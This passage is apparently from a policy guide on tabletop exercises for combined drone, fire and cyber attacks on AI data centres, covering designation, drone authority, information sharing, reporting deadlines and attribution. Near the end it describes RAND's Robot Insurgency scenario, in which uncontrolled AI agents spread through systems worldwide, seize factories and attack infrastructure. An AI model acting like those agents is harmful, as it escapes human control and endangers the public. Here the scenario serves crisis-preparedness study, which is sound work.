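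This may overstate the gap. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said in written testimony published with that of Visner (2026) that data centres fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications. CISA is responsible for both, so it would probably be called either way, but it lacks an up-to-date public plan. According to Montgomery, the latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, and the last finished national plan from 2013.

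Three of the four witnesses favoured some kind of separate designation, which the UK already has. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, an industry association, saw a benefit in giving data centres their own coordinating council, the body through which companies in a sector deal with government. Montgomery suggested grouping data centres with cloud providers, since the same companies often own both. Samuel Visner, who chairs the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, considered it absolutely necessary to treat data centres as critical infrastructure.

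Designation also brings practical help. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, says in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) that the government prioritises designated sectors and gives them incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free. Johnson also describes an August report in which the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a broader AI sector, led by CISA, that includes models, weights, chips and data centres. One attraction of this broader sector is that, in a combined attack, the stolen weights and the burning building would both belong to it.

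The fourth witness, Scott Algeier, runs the IT-ISAC, through which technology companies exchange threat information. Algeier told the panel that data centres were "integrated already" into discussions of critical infrastructure, and that the IT-ISAC had set up a group for them. It's less clear whether Algeier opposes a new sector. CyberScoop reports that Algeier didn't take a position, while MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reports that all the witnesses agreed when asked whether Congress should copy the UK.

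CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has a stronger argument against relying on sectors. He wants to concentrate on the particular systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, the "crown jewels" (GovCIO Media, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). By November the agency had picked about 100 vital companies for targeted talks (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). On this view, a few frontier clusters need close attention but an ordinary data centre full of company email doesn't. A new sector could also set off a turf war over who runs it, as Hayden predicted, with the Commerce and Treasury departments already playing larger roles in AI.

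The existing arrangement has a poor recent record, though. According to Algeier's own testimony, a CISA team studying dependencies related to data centres wanted to meet the IT-ISAC's group, but the meetings didn't happen because the team was furloughed during government shutdowns. Designating a new sector wouldn't have prevented that. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce (McKay, 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*), and a designation without more staff would mostly mean another plan for the remaining staff to write.

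By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had created the new sector. In May, U.S. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act*. It would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to produce, through CISA, a strategy for defending data centres and protecting the people around them. A Senate bill from June, the *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026*, would have CISA work with other agencies to update the plans for each sector. Neither bill would settle the argument about a new sector. The headlines on the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page mention new cybersecurity legislation in November, but no data centre designation.

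Exercise planners shouldn't assume that CISA would lead in practice. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from the task force. If every player defers to CISA, the facilitator can have someone from the White House call the operator directly to ask for a briefing, then watch whether anyone tells CISA.

### Who may act against drones

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group connected with the law firm Venable, has run two exercises that tested legal authority over drones. The earlier one was a three-hour exercise in Grand Forks, North Dakota, apparently in autumn 2025. Four teams represented an air base, an electricity provider, a university and the local government of a fictional town called "Minor Spoon". They received warnings of an attack, responded to it, and then worked on recovery during the scenario's next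 day, while more drones might still be coming.

Most of them could do little about the drones themselves. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, only the Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments could legally stop a drone or use active detection, which sends out radio signals, and only to protect certain sites. Parts of the Justice and Homeland Security powers had expired on 30 September. State and local officials and the owners of critical infrastructure had no such authority.

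The law had changed by the time of the 2026 exercise in Detroit, which brought together more than 80 people from US and Canadian agencies, the police, infrastructure operators and technology companies. In the scenario, swarms of drones took off from a ship on Lake St. Clair, between the two countries. They attacked two bridges, a tunnel, electrical substations and the crowd at a motor race, all in just over seven minutes.

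A US law called the SAFER SKIES Act had by then given state and local officials some counter-drone powers. Participants said limited training and resources were slowing the use of these powers. The Justice and Homeland Security departments have since issued a rule on which equipment is permitted and what training officers need. The powers belong to public officials, so a data centre's guards would still have to call the police.

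The organisers' accounts contain lessons but no measurements. One finding of the Grand Forks exercise was that detection is key, but DroneShield, which sells drone detection equipment, supported the exercise. The findings about legal authority are more reliable because a lawyer can check them against the statutes, but they go out of date quickly.

If an attack lasts seven minutes and the nearest trained officers are 20 minutes away, they will arrive too late to use their legal powers against the first wave. In the first hours, officials can decide where to station those officers in case of another wave. In March 2026, the trouble in Bahrain began more than 17 hours after the first strike in the UAE, which would be long enough to move a team. A facilitator can ask the police player to name the nearest officer with the training, equipment and authority to act over private land. The facilitator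 can also ask where the drone would come down. Some of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam's constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026).

A proposed federal aviation rule would let certain fixed sites request restrictions on drone flights. The restrictions would make it easier for guards to tell a hostile drone from a hobbyist's, though attackers would ignore them. The Center objects that the rule as drafted would collect sites' vulnerabilities and security plans in one large database, which would be a target.

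### Whether to warn or guard other sites

Officials can warn every operator in a few minutes, but they can't guard every site. Subramanyam's office counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States. Keeping one guard post staffed day and night takes about five people, so four posts would take 20 people per site, or 80,000 across 4,000 sites. Guarding only the 20 most important campuses would take 400. Someone has to choose those 20 beforehand, and a company's place on CISA's list of 100 doesn't show which of its buildings matters most.

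Members of Congress faced a similar choice in a war game that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a scenario set in summer 2027. China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan, and US officials can't tell whether it is coercion, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are attacking the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. Some attacks cause immediate disruption, while others seem meant to keep access for later. Players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving troops would deter China or make things worse.

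The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes a war game in which an AI agent, trained on public information about US and Chinese cyber strategy, simulated coordinated attacks. Members of Congress responded as US officials and advisers. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the members' participation, afterwards doubted that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents. An automated opponent could also help a small team planning a data centre exercise test what happens when the attacker reacts to the guards' new positions.

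The members played in private, and there is no public record of which networks they chose to protect. CSIS's related report hints at the results by suggesting that financial incentives for ports and transport authorities would address issues that came up in the exercise. The players had a likely adversary from the start, which made the scenario easier in that respect than a data centre attack. The published lists of targets focus on transport and utilities. Exercise designers could add data centres to the list and ask players which freight line or port they would leave less protected as a result.

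Warnings can also cause harm. If officials tell every operator in Virginia that someone is tampering with cooling systems, several may shut down at once, which could disturb the grid. Officials should therefore tell the grid operator first, then ask the data centre operators for an easy check, such as comparing the temperature on the screen with a thermometer in the hall. They can also state that nobody has confirmed a link between the sites. On the fictional campus, that warning could go out soon after 14:50, well before the news story at 18:30.

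### Who gets scarce computing capacity

The American Security Project calls "continuity of compute" (keeping AI data centres running through disruption) a matter of critical national importance. On the fictional campus, halls 1 and 2 hold 250,000 chips that serve customers. If the developer can find 50,000 spare chips elsewhere to replace them, it can serve a fifth of the normal load, and somebody has to decide which customers get that capacity.

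The developer would normally decide which users get computing first, based on its contracts. Officials have a reason to step in if the contracts put an advertising company ahead of a hospital, but the government may be a customer too, and its defence ministry will probably ask to go first. It would help if someone without a stake in the result, such as a health or emergency management official, kept a list of users who have no fallback. The list should include how much computing each user needs for essential work, since a hospital may need the model for urgent scans but can wait for help with letters.

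A rival developer could also pause its training and lend chips. Lending the missing 200,000 chips for three days would cost it $43.2 million (200,000 chips × 72 hours × $3 per chip-hour). Players need to know who would pay and whether the government has any legal power to order the loan. The attacked developer might refuse the offer, because it would have to put its weights on a competitor's machines just after a suspected theft.

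### What to tell the public

The first message needs to go to the people living beside the campus, telling them whether the smoke is dangerous, which roads are closed and whether to stay indoors. Officials can tell them this without knowing who attacked. The next message needs to go to customers. An instruction to use the paper procedure until noon is more useful to a hospital than a statement that the government is monitoring the situation. RAND's participants similarly preferred specific, practical information for the people most at risk to either broad warnings or silence.

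Officials find the cause harder to talk about. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends preparing explanations of an AI crisis that would win public support for the response without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. Saying too little is also a problem. AWS's early notices about a "localized power issue" gave customers no reason to move their data out of the region. In a reasonable early statement, officials would confirm the explosion, say that investigators don't yet know the cause, and give the time of the next update.

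At hour 40 of the fictional scenario, the minister repeats an unproven claim of responsibility that appeared eight hours earlier. The communications player has those eight hours to prevent this, and will probably fail without an agreed rule that nobody speaks about the cause or the model weights until a named official has cleared the wording. The developer needs to accept the same rule, because its chief executive can reach as many people as the minister can.

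### When to involve allies

Allies may need a warning before they can offer help. If a foreign data centre uses the same cooling controls, its operator would want to know about the false readings within hours. RAND's participants disagreed over whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Wide sharing lets more operators check their equipment, but it also reveals to the attacker what investigators have noticed. Officials could warn widely about the false readings and keep the evidence about their source within the smaller group.

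The RAND players also found international negotiations too slow for the crisis, so governments need to agree on the channels beforehand. Chatham House suggests diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War's "red phones", along with networks of experts. The EU has more formal procedures for getting incident response support from its Cybersecurity Reserve. Players had to follow them in Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise on attacks against transport. This was a first for the exercise series, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*.

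In Detroit, participants praised the cooperation between US and Canadian agencies but found that different legal powers and procedures could complicate a joint response. They wanted shared playbooks and communication protocols for drone incidents that cross the border. A data centre exercise can test similar legal differences with a short inject in which, at hour 20, a foreign cyber agency asks for the false temperature records, which belong to the operator and are now evidence in an FBI investigation. The players have to work out who can release the records and whether that person can be reached.

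## What exercises have shown about information sharing

The foreign agency in that inject knows exactly which records it wants, but most players don't know who holds useful information or whom to call about it. Exercises have exposed this problem fairly well but have been much less effective at solving it.

### CISA's two AI exercises

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts attended the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense and Justice departments.

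The scenario was a cyberattack on a system that uses AI. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, CISA kept the details confidential, as organisers usually do, but CISA official Clayton Romans said the incident reflected threats the agency was already seeing. CISA later posted the scenario for others to use. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* cover companies' response procedures and what information companies and the government could usefully share, but not buildings, their power supplies or their guards.

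The most concrete finding came from Romans, who told Axios that the exercise helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations when an AI incident happens. This modest benefit justified a four-hour exercise, but contact lists go out of date, and some of the people the companies met in Reston have probably left after CISA's staff cuts.

CISA used a second exercise, later in 2024, to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure companies that use AI in their operations. This is a good use of a tabletop because the people who would have to follow the document could point out problems before it was final. The final *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and weaknesses to CISA, gives checklists of what to include, and describes what CISA does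 with a report. An exercise planner could give the incident checklist to the player representing the AI developer when the large data transfer begins, and see how much of it they can fill in.

There is little public sign of progress since then. In September 2025, eight months after the playbook was published, CISA's page on the exercises still described it as something the agency would write. An outdated web page is weak evidence, but the staff cuts and CISA's absence from the White House AI task force also suggest little progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for new work, including an information sharing centre (ISAC) for AI and an update of CISA's general incident response playbooks to cover AI. Planners can still use the 2025 playbook but should check that the contact addresses in it are still monitored.

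### Naming who lacks what

One participant in the first exercise thought CISA had run it well but was asking too vague a question. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve because it covers so many kinds of information and so many possible relationships between those who have it and those who want it. A cloud provider, a company that sells AI as a service and a security vendor have different data and different concerns, and they may also be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. Even government agencies sometimes struggle to share with each other. Lucas suggests identifying what information each party lacks, which may show that the channels already exist and that people aren't using them because sharing seems riskier than keeping quiet.

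An exercise is a good place to do this because the designer knows who holds each fact. The table applies Lucas's approach to the fictional campus. The last row would need an extra inject.

| Who holds the fact | Who needs it, and by when | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's infrastructure team knows that the large transfer is its own backup | The fire commander, before cutting the power at 1:20 | The team works for another company, possibly in another city, and has never heard of the commander |
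| The electric utility knows that the undamaged line can carry power from hour 8 | Whoever can accept for the campus, by 7:30 | The utility has the number of a manager who has gone home to sleep |
| The shift engineer knows that the screen for hall 2 showed a false temperature | Other operators with similar controls, as soon as possible | The operator's lawyers don't want to admit a weakness |
| Federal investigators know which control computers they want to keep | The contractor who will start wiping them at 13:00 | Nobody has told the investigators that there is a contractor |
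| An intelligence agency has a secret report of tampering with cooling controls | The shift engineer, before trusting another reading | The engineer has no security clearance |

A new information sharing agreement would solve perhaps two of these five problems. The utility mostly needs a better contact number. The third row probably matters most outside the campus. The technician reports that the screen is wrong about 14 hours before two other operators report frozen readings, so an early warning could have prompted them to check their own halls much sooner.

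### What three rounds of GridEx found

GridEx is the largest exercise in North America on combined physical and cyber attacks. NERC's E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information sharing centre, runs it every two years. Participants in GridEx VIII played from their own workplaces on 18 and 19 November 2025, and executives held a tabletop on the 20th, according to the American Public Power Association. More than 370 organisations took part, up from about 250 in 2023. SecurityWeek attributes part of the growth to new, easier ways of joining, and MRO reports a 70 per cent rise in participation by small and medium utilities. SkySafe's *Modernize Energy Grid Security with These 5 Takeaways from GridEx VIII* (2026) reports that over 28,000 people took part.

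The scenario combined cyber incidents, physical attacks on substations, drones and disrupted telecommunications. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* describes how, in the tabletop, drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station, and grid companies had to cut off many customers to keep the rest of the system stable. According to Utility Dive, the drones at the nuclear station targeted its switchyard, the equipment that connects a power station to the grid. A data centre exercise could use the same sequence of events, because a campus might lose power this way without any damage to its own site.

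NERC released its lessons on 2 March 2026, a day after the first drone hit an AWS site in the UAE. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces the main recommendations. One is that US and Canadian military bases work with the industry to develop a shared understanding of how much reliable electricity critical defence sites need. A utility can't prioritise a load it doesn't know about. The same problem arises if part of an AI cluster does work for the armed forces, and the information then has to pass through the AI developer as well to get from the ministry to the utility.

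NERC also wants reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council to improve their communication so that it holds up in a large emergency. Reliability coordinators watch the grid across a whole region and can order utilities to act. The council, a group of chief executives, is the industry's main link to the government in a disaster. If the two don't communicate well, executives could be answering a minister's questions without knowing the current state of the grid. The same problem arises at a cluster if the developer's chief executive is talking to the minister while the site manager, who knows which halls are burning, is talking to the fire brigade.

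Participants told NERC that agencies had issued a "variety of guidance" on drones, and they wanted one consistent version. The Department of Homeland Security had already published advice on detection equipment, but companies still weren't sure which laws applied to using it. Kimberly Mielcarek of NERC told Utility Dive that utilities now use detection to learn what normal drone traffic near their sites looks like, and can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". A data centre operator could ask the neighbouring utility for its record of normal traffic to help guards judge whether a drone is unusual. SkySafe, which sells drone detection, takes GridEx as a call to deploy it now. NERC itself recommended that governments identify what companies may legally use.

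Communication was also the main subject of the two earlier rounds. In GridEx VI, in November 2021, the executives' scenario included a widespread loss of landline and mobile service. Manny Cancel, who then headed the E-ISAC, told Utility Dive that it tested how much electricity and telecommunications companies depend on each other. Phone masts need power, and crews need phones to restore it. NERC's *Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event* recommends closer routine and emergency coordination with natural gas companies, which supply fuel to many power stations. GridEx VII, in 2023, led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links working and on coordination between industry and the federal governments in a large crisis, according to Daily Energy Insider. The executives met again in late March 2024 to agree on the recommendations,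 and Cancel said several companies had started to carry them out.

The advice has been similar in all three rounds, which may be partly because nobody follows it. But the organisers also wrote lost communications into the scenarios, so participants were bound to discuss them. The advice has also become more specific, moving from general calls for coordination to a named link between the coordinators and the chief executives. The bigger limitation is that the recommendations don't include timings, so planners can't use them to estimate how many minutes a warning takes to get from a substation to a government duty officer. An exercise played from 370 workplaces would be an unusually good place to measure that.

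GridEx VIII also started less than a week after a long federal shutdown ended. Participants reported no disruption from the shutdown, according to RTO Insider's *E-ISAC* (2026). By contrast, furloughs stopped CISA's staff from meeting the IT-ISAC's data centre group, as its director told Congress. GridEx may have avoided disruption because an industry body runs it.

### Why people keep quiet

Operators fear that sharing warnings will expose them to liability. If an operator tells its competitors that an intruder controlled its temperature readings, a customer's lawyer may later quote the warning in court. The operator also gets little in return. Suppose a warning costs it $2 million in legal advice and lost business, and gives each of 20 other operators a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a $100 million loss. The warning is worth 20 × 0.01 × $100 million = $20 million to the others and nothing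 to the operator that sends it. Legal protection reduces the $2 million, but the operator still needs a reason to share. The best reason is probably that the others will warn it next time, so it helps if the same people meet regularly.

In the United States, the main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of a cyber threat, and from some antitrust claims, if they follow its rules. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and then extended it only until 30 September 2026, so the lawyer in an exercise should know whether it is in force that day. These lapses and short extensions also make it hard for a company to base a standing procedure on the law. Because the law is about cyber threats, a record of false temperature readings would probably qualify but a photograph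 of a hole in the fence probably wouldn't, even though the two are equally important in a combined attack.

Tabletop exercises are likely to understate this obstacle, because players can share fictional information freely without being sued. A facilitator can restore some of the pressure by asking the company's lawyer to approve the exact wording of a warning, and by timing how long that takes.

Secret intelligence causes a different kind of delay. An agency may know that a group is tampering with cooling controls but be unable to tell a shift engineer who has no clearance. Clearing more staff helps, but the cleared person may be asleep or on holiday, and may not be allowed to pass the information to the engineer. It works better to send the instruction without the reason. "Check the temperature in every hall by hand and call us if it differs from the screen" reveals very little about how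 the agency found out. The cyber agency's player should bring a few such messages, already approved for release, because declassifying a report at 1 a.m. would take much longer than the eight-minute windows in the first turn.

Customer contracts can prevent sharing even if everyone wants to help. A hosting contract may treat the location of a customer's machines, their logs or even the customer's name as confidential. The operator then needs permission from the AI developer, which may need it from its own customers. Getting permission might take a phone call on a campus with one tenant and weeks on a campus with 200. Companies can add an emergency clause that lets the operator share a short list of technical facts without naming anyone. Most of what other operators need isn't about customers, such as the model of the cooling controller and how it malfunctioned.

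Evidence is also scattered across companies. The utility has the voltage readings, the operator has the door and cooling logs, the developer has records of what the chips were doing, and the phone company knows which links failed. These records are hard to line up because the companies' clocks may disagree. If the utility records a voltage dip at 1:00:04 and the operator records the hall going dark at 12:59:30, the hall seems to have failed first. But if the operator's clock is a minute slow, the hall went dark 26 seconds after the dip. Someone should ask each company how it sets its clocks before anyone draws conclusions about the cause. RAND's exercises showed how much governments rely on a developer's own account, and a shared timeline gives officials something to check it against.

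### When the phones stop working

An attack on a cluster could disable the tools people would use to discuss it. The operator's email, chat and staff directory may run in the damaged halls or on another company's cloud that depends on those halls. The login system may also fail, locking staff out of services that still work. The intruder may also be reading staff messages, so announcing in the company chat that the team is about to block an outgoing transfer of stolen data could warn the intruder.

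People therefore need a way to talk that doesn't depend on the campus. Satellite phones are an obvious choice, if they are charged and people know the numbers to call. Radios work well on site. The US government runs services that give emergency calls priority on landline and mobile networks, which helps when a network is crowded but not when the mast has no power. A paper list of names and numbers is useful in all these cases. It should include a code word or a call-back procedure, because a caller who claims to be from the FBI may be lying.

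A facilitator can easily test this in a tabletop by collecting everyone's phones and laptops at the start of the second turn and announcing that email and mobile service have failed. Players may then speak to another organisation only if they can show the number and the device they would use. Someone usually offers to walk across the room and tell the utility directly, and the facilitator can then ask how far away the utility's control room is.

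### Deadlines in days and decisions in minutes

Several laws require companies to report incidents. They differ in what they cover, and some would miss much of a combined attack.

| Rule | Would it cover an attack on a cluster? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only partly. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts if it leads to death or injury; theft alone does not, and neither does a fire | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
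| New York RAISE Act | Probably with similar gaps, since the amended law borrows heavily from California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US federal CIRCIA rule | The cyber half, if the company falls within a critical infrastructure sector; a drone strike alone would not count | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes there was an incident; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Applies only once a final rule takes effect; CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026 |
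| EU NIS2 directive | Both halves, for most cloud and data centre providers serving the EU, if the disruption is significant | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that | In force through national laws, some of which came late |
| US grid rules | Only the utility's side | One hour for the most serious events | In force |

Surprisingly, California's SB 53 would apparently not require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft hurt someone or led to a catastrophe. The law does cover other kinds of dangerous incidents, and legislators seem to have been thinking more about harm caused by models than about attacks on the buildings that house them. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but the deadline won't matter for such a theft if the law doesn't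 cover it either.

NIS2 is the best fit because its definition of an incident includes anything that makes a service unavailable, whether the cause is a virus or a fire. But its data centre category leaves out buildings that a company runs purely for itself, so NIS2 might not cover a developer that owns its campus and only trains models there.

Electric utilities have the shortest reporting deadline. ReliabilityFirst's *Technical Talk with RF* (2026) reminds them to send cyber incident reports to both the E-ISAC and CISA. On the fictional campus, the utility might have to report the damage to its substation by about 2 a.m. on Saturday, an hour after it happens. A company with 72 hours to report has until 1 a.m. on Tuesday, when the scenario ends, and a developer with 15 days has until a Sunday two weeks later. The first official report to reach Washington could therefore describe a damaged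 substation without mentioning AI.

None of these deadlines, such as 72 hours or 15 days, is short enough to help with a decision due in eight minutes. Most also start only when the company discovers the incident or reasonably believes there was one, which gives a nervous company a reason to delay reaching a conclusion. Note-takers should record when someone first says there may be an intruder, because regulators may later ask when that happened.

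The long deadlines make sense for a formal report, which needs accurate facts and a lawyer's attention. But staff may treat the report as the warning and wait for it. A warning to other operators can be four sentences long, and needs to cover what staff saw, when they saw it, what others should check and what nobody has confirmed yet. Among the laws, NIS2 comes closest to this with its early warning, in which a company mainly has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. In an exercise, the facilitator could give players 15 minutes to send the short warning and leave the formal report for the last turn. If the lawyer insists on combining them, the players will see how the delay affects the operators waiting for the warning.

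### Whether AI needs its own sharing centre

The AI Action Plan would have the Department of Homeland Security lead an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan devotes a single sentence to it and doesn't say who would join, who would pay or whether it would be staffed at night. A dedicated centre is attractive because AI developers have problems that other industries don't. An analyst at an electricity or general technology centre may not see why a slightly altered checkpoint is alarming, or know which other developers use the same training software. An AI specialist would know both and could call those developers.

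Lucas doubts that AI is different enough to need new structures. On this view, AI is a technique that hospitals, banks and security companies will all use, and their existing processes can adapt, even to a faster pace. This is convincing for a hospital whose AI scheduling tool breaks down, but less so for a cluster, because its most valuable contents are the model weights and no existing sector has much experience of protecting an asset like that.

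The existing information-sharing centres have a lot to offer a cluster in a combined attack. The IT-ISAC already has a data centre group. The E-ISAC served more than 1,900 members and partners in 2025, according to ReliabilityFirst, and it knows how to handle a damaged substation. Speakers at a Texas panel covered by RTO Insider said that cooperation among such centres was increasingly essential for getting through a crisis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also announced an agreement in 2025 under which its members share information on threats and vulnerabilities. That agreement could handle a warning about stolen model weights, but the fire service and the grid operator aren't members of the forum.

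A new centre would also add a call for people at the campus, who may already have to reach the fire brigade, the police, the utility, the grid operator, the developer, the FBI, CISA and the IT-ISAC on the night of the attack. If one person makes those eight calls at five minutes each, they take 40 minutes, or five decision windows in the first turn, so a ninth call is worth making only if it replaces some of the others.

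Sharing centres often encourage members to report by removing their names before passing a warning on. That works among 1,900 organisations, but only a handful of companies run frontier clusters. If a warning mentioned a large campus that lost two halls on Saturday morning, every member would know whose it was. The members would also compete for the same customers and chips, which is the mixture of relationships that Lucas warned about.

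The best arrangement for now is probably a small AI desk inside an existing information-sharing centre. It would be staffed day and night by people who understand model weights and checkpoints, and it would have direct lines to the E-ISAC and CISA. It could become a separate centre if it outgrew its host. An exercise could test the idea cheaply. One group would use only today's channels to get the false temperature warning from the fictional campus to two other operators, and a second group would also have the AI desk. If the desk doesn't make the warning arrive sooner or make it more useful, the money would be better spent on keeping the phone lists up to date.

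## How long attribution takes and how to decide without it

Ministers and executives may have to respond before anyone knows who attacked. Investigators might have an answer within hours if guards catch someone at the fence, or never if the attackers were careful and nobody talks. An exercise that covers three days will usually end before there is a firm answer, so players need practice at deciding without one.

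### From traces to a public accusation

Investigators of a cyberattack begin with technical traces. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, they usually look first at the intruders' methods and malicious software, then try to find the machines that controlled the software. They combine the results with what government and industry analysts know about the attacker's likely reasons for choosing this victim. At a data centre, the traces would include login records, changes to the cooling settings and the addresses that received data. Such traces lead to a machine, but the intruders have often taken it over from someone uninvolved. If the machine is abroad, investigators need another country's help to examine it.

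Physical evidence can help identify the attackers and their equipment, but it may not show who sponsored them. Police can look for a vehicle, tool marks on the fence, the remains of a drone, or a phone that was near the substation at 1 a.m. A part number might identify the factory that made a drone, but several armies and militias may fly the same model. Even a suspect in custody may not know who paid for the attack.

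Intelligence can connect the person or the machine to whoever gave the order. An agency that was already listening to the right conversation could have an answer within the hour, while one that has to recruit a source could need months.

The certainty an attribution needs depends on the decision it will inform. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* compares the problem to a shooting, in which the justice system has to identify the shooter with enough certainty to punish them. An operator needs far less certainty to block an address, and a government considering an air strike should want a great deal.

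Players also tend to misread "confidence". When US intelligence analysts say they have low confidence in a judgement, they mean that the evidence behind it is thin or doubtful, not that the judgement is unlikely to be true. They can think a country is probably responsible and still have low confidence in that judgement. In an exercise, the agency's player should state both the likelihood and the strength of the evidence, for example "about 70 per cent likely, but we have only one source".

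The last step, publicly naming the attacker, is a political decision. Ministers who know who did it may still say nothing because they want to protect a source or have no response ready. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung found that when governments officially accuse someone, they only sometimes mention evidence or say how likely they are to be right. It also found that states increasingly coordinate their accusations, which makes them more persuasive but probably slower, since each ally will want to see the evidence first.

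### Two investigations at different speeds

A combined attack leads to two investigations, which rarely finish together. The table gives rough planning figures for a scenario writer.

| Evidence | Earliest useful result | What could delay it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses and camera images | Minutes | Someone has tampered with the cameras | Who sent the person they saw |
| Debris, tools and vehicles | Hours | The fire commander keeps investigators out; a laboratory test takes 12 hours | Who gave the order |
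| Login and network records | Hours | A power cut has erased the machines' memory | Who was at the keyboard |
| Malicious software | Days to weeks | Analysts have to find an intact copy first | Whether another group copied the code |
| Intelligence | An hour if an agency was already listening, otherwise months | Secrecy rules | How to convince people who can't see it |

The physical investigation often produces the first answer, as it probably did at the AWS sites in March 2026. But a fire could keep police out of a substation for a day while the cyber team gets login records within an hour, so a scenario writer can have either investigation produce the first answer.

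Players may wrongly apply an early answer about one half of the attack to the whole. Suppose police are 80 per cent sure that a certain group damaged the substation, and the cyber agency is 60 per cent sure that the same group tampered with the control systems. The chance that it did both is between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on how closely the two events are linked. A minister who has heard "80 per cent" will probably apply that number to the whole attack. Investigators should therefore report separately on who caused the physical damage, who tampered with the control systems, and whether they were working together.

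Players made a similar mistake in a 2019 cyber war game held by the US Naval War College. According to Control Global's *The gap between war games and reality*, they assumed that the opposing Red team had put malicious software in the electricity grid. After the game, they learned that the software was only background noise from other sources. The intrusions they had seen in the finance and electricity sectors were meant to influence another state's elections.

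### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The most relevant exercise on acting before attribution is RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it, held over two months from spring 2025. The exercise uses RAND's "Day After" format, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis in two turns, with no preparation.

The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, who chairs the committee. Each player represented the interests of an office without having to imitate the person who holds it. At the start of each turn, an expert briefed them on the crisis and took questions. The players then discussed objectives and options and recommended a course of action to the president.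 A note-taker recorded what they argued about and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. At the end, the facilitator asked them to look back at their first decisions.

In turn 1, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In turn 2, about a week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

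In all four runs, the players spent turn 1 discussing who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players thought suitable | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
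| An uncontrolled AI system | Lock down networks quickly in many countries | Essential partner |

These responses are incompatible because the United States can't rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking China for close cooperation on its networks. A wrong guess would also be hard to undo. If the attacker was an AI system, a military mobilisation would alienate China, whose help mattered most, while the agents kept spreading.

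The players therefore looked for no-regret actions, meaning steps worth taking whoever turned out to be responsible. They named three kinds:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles

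The players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Not knowing made them favour more aggressive responses and more disruptive preventive measures. In turn 2, players in every run wished they already had a back channel to China. They also wanted ways to strike back at the AI agents, and their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

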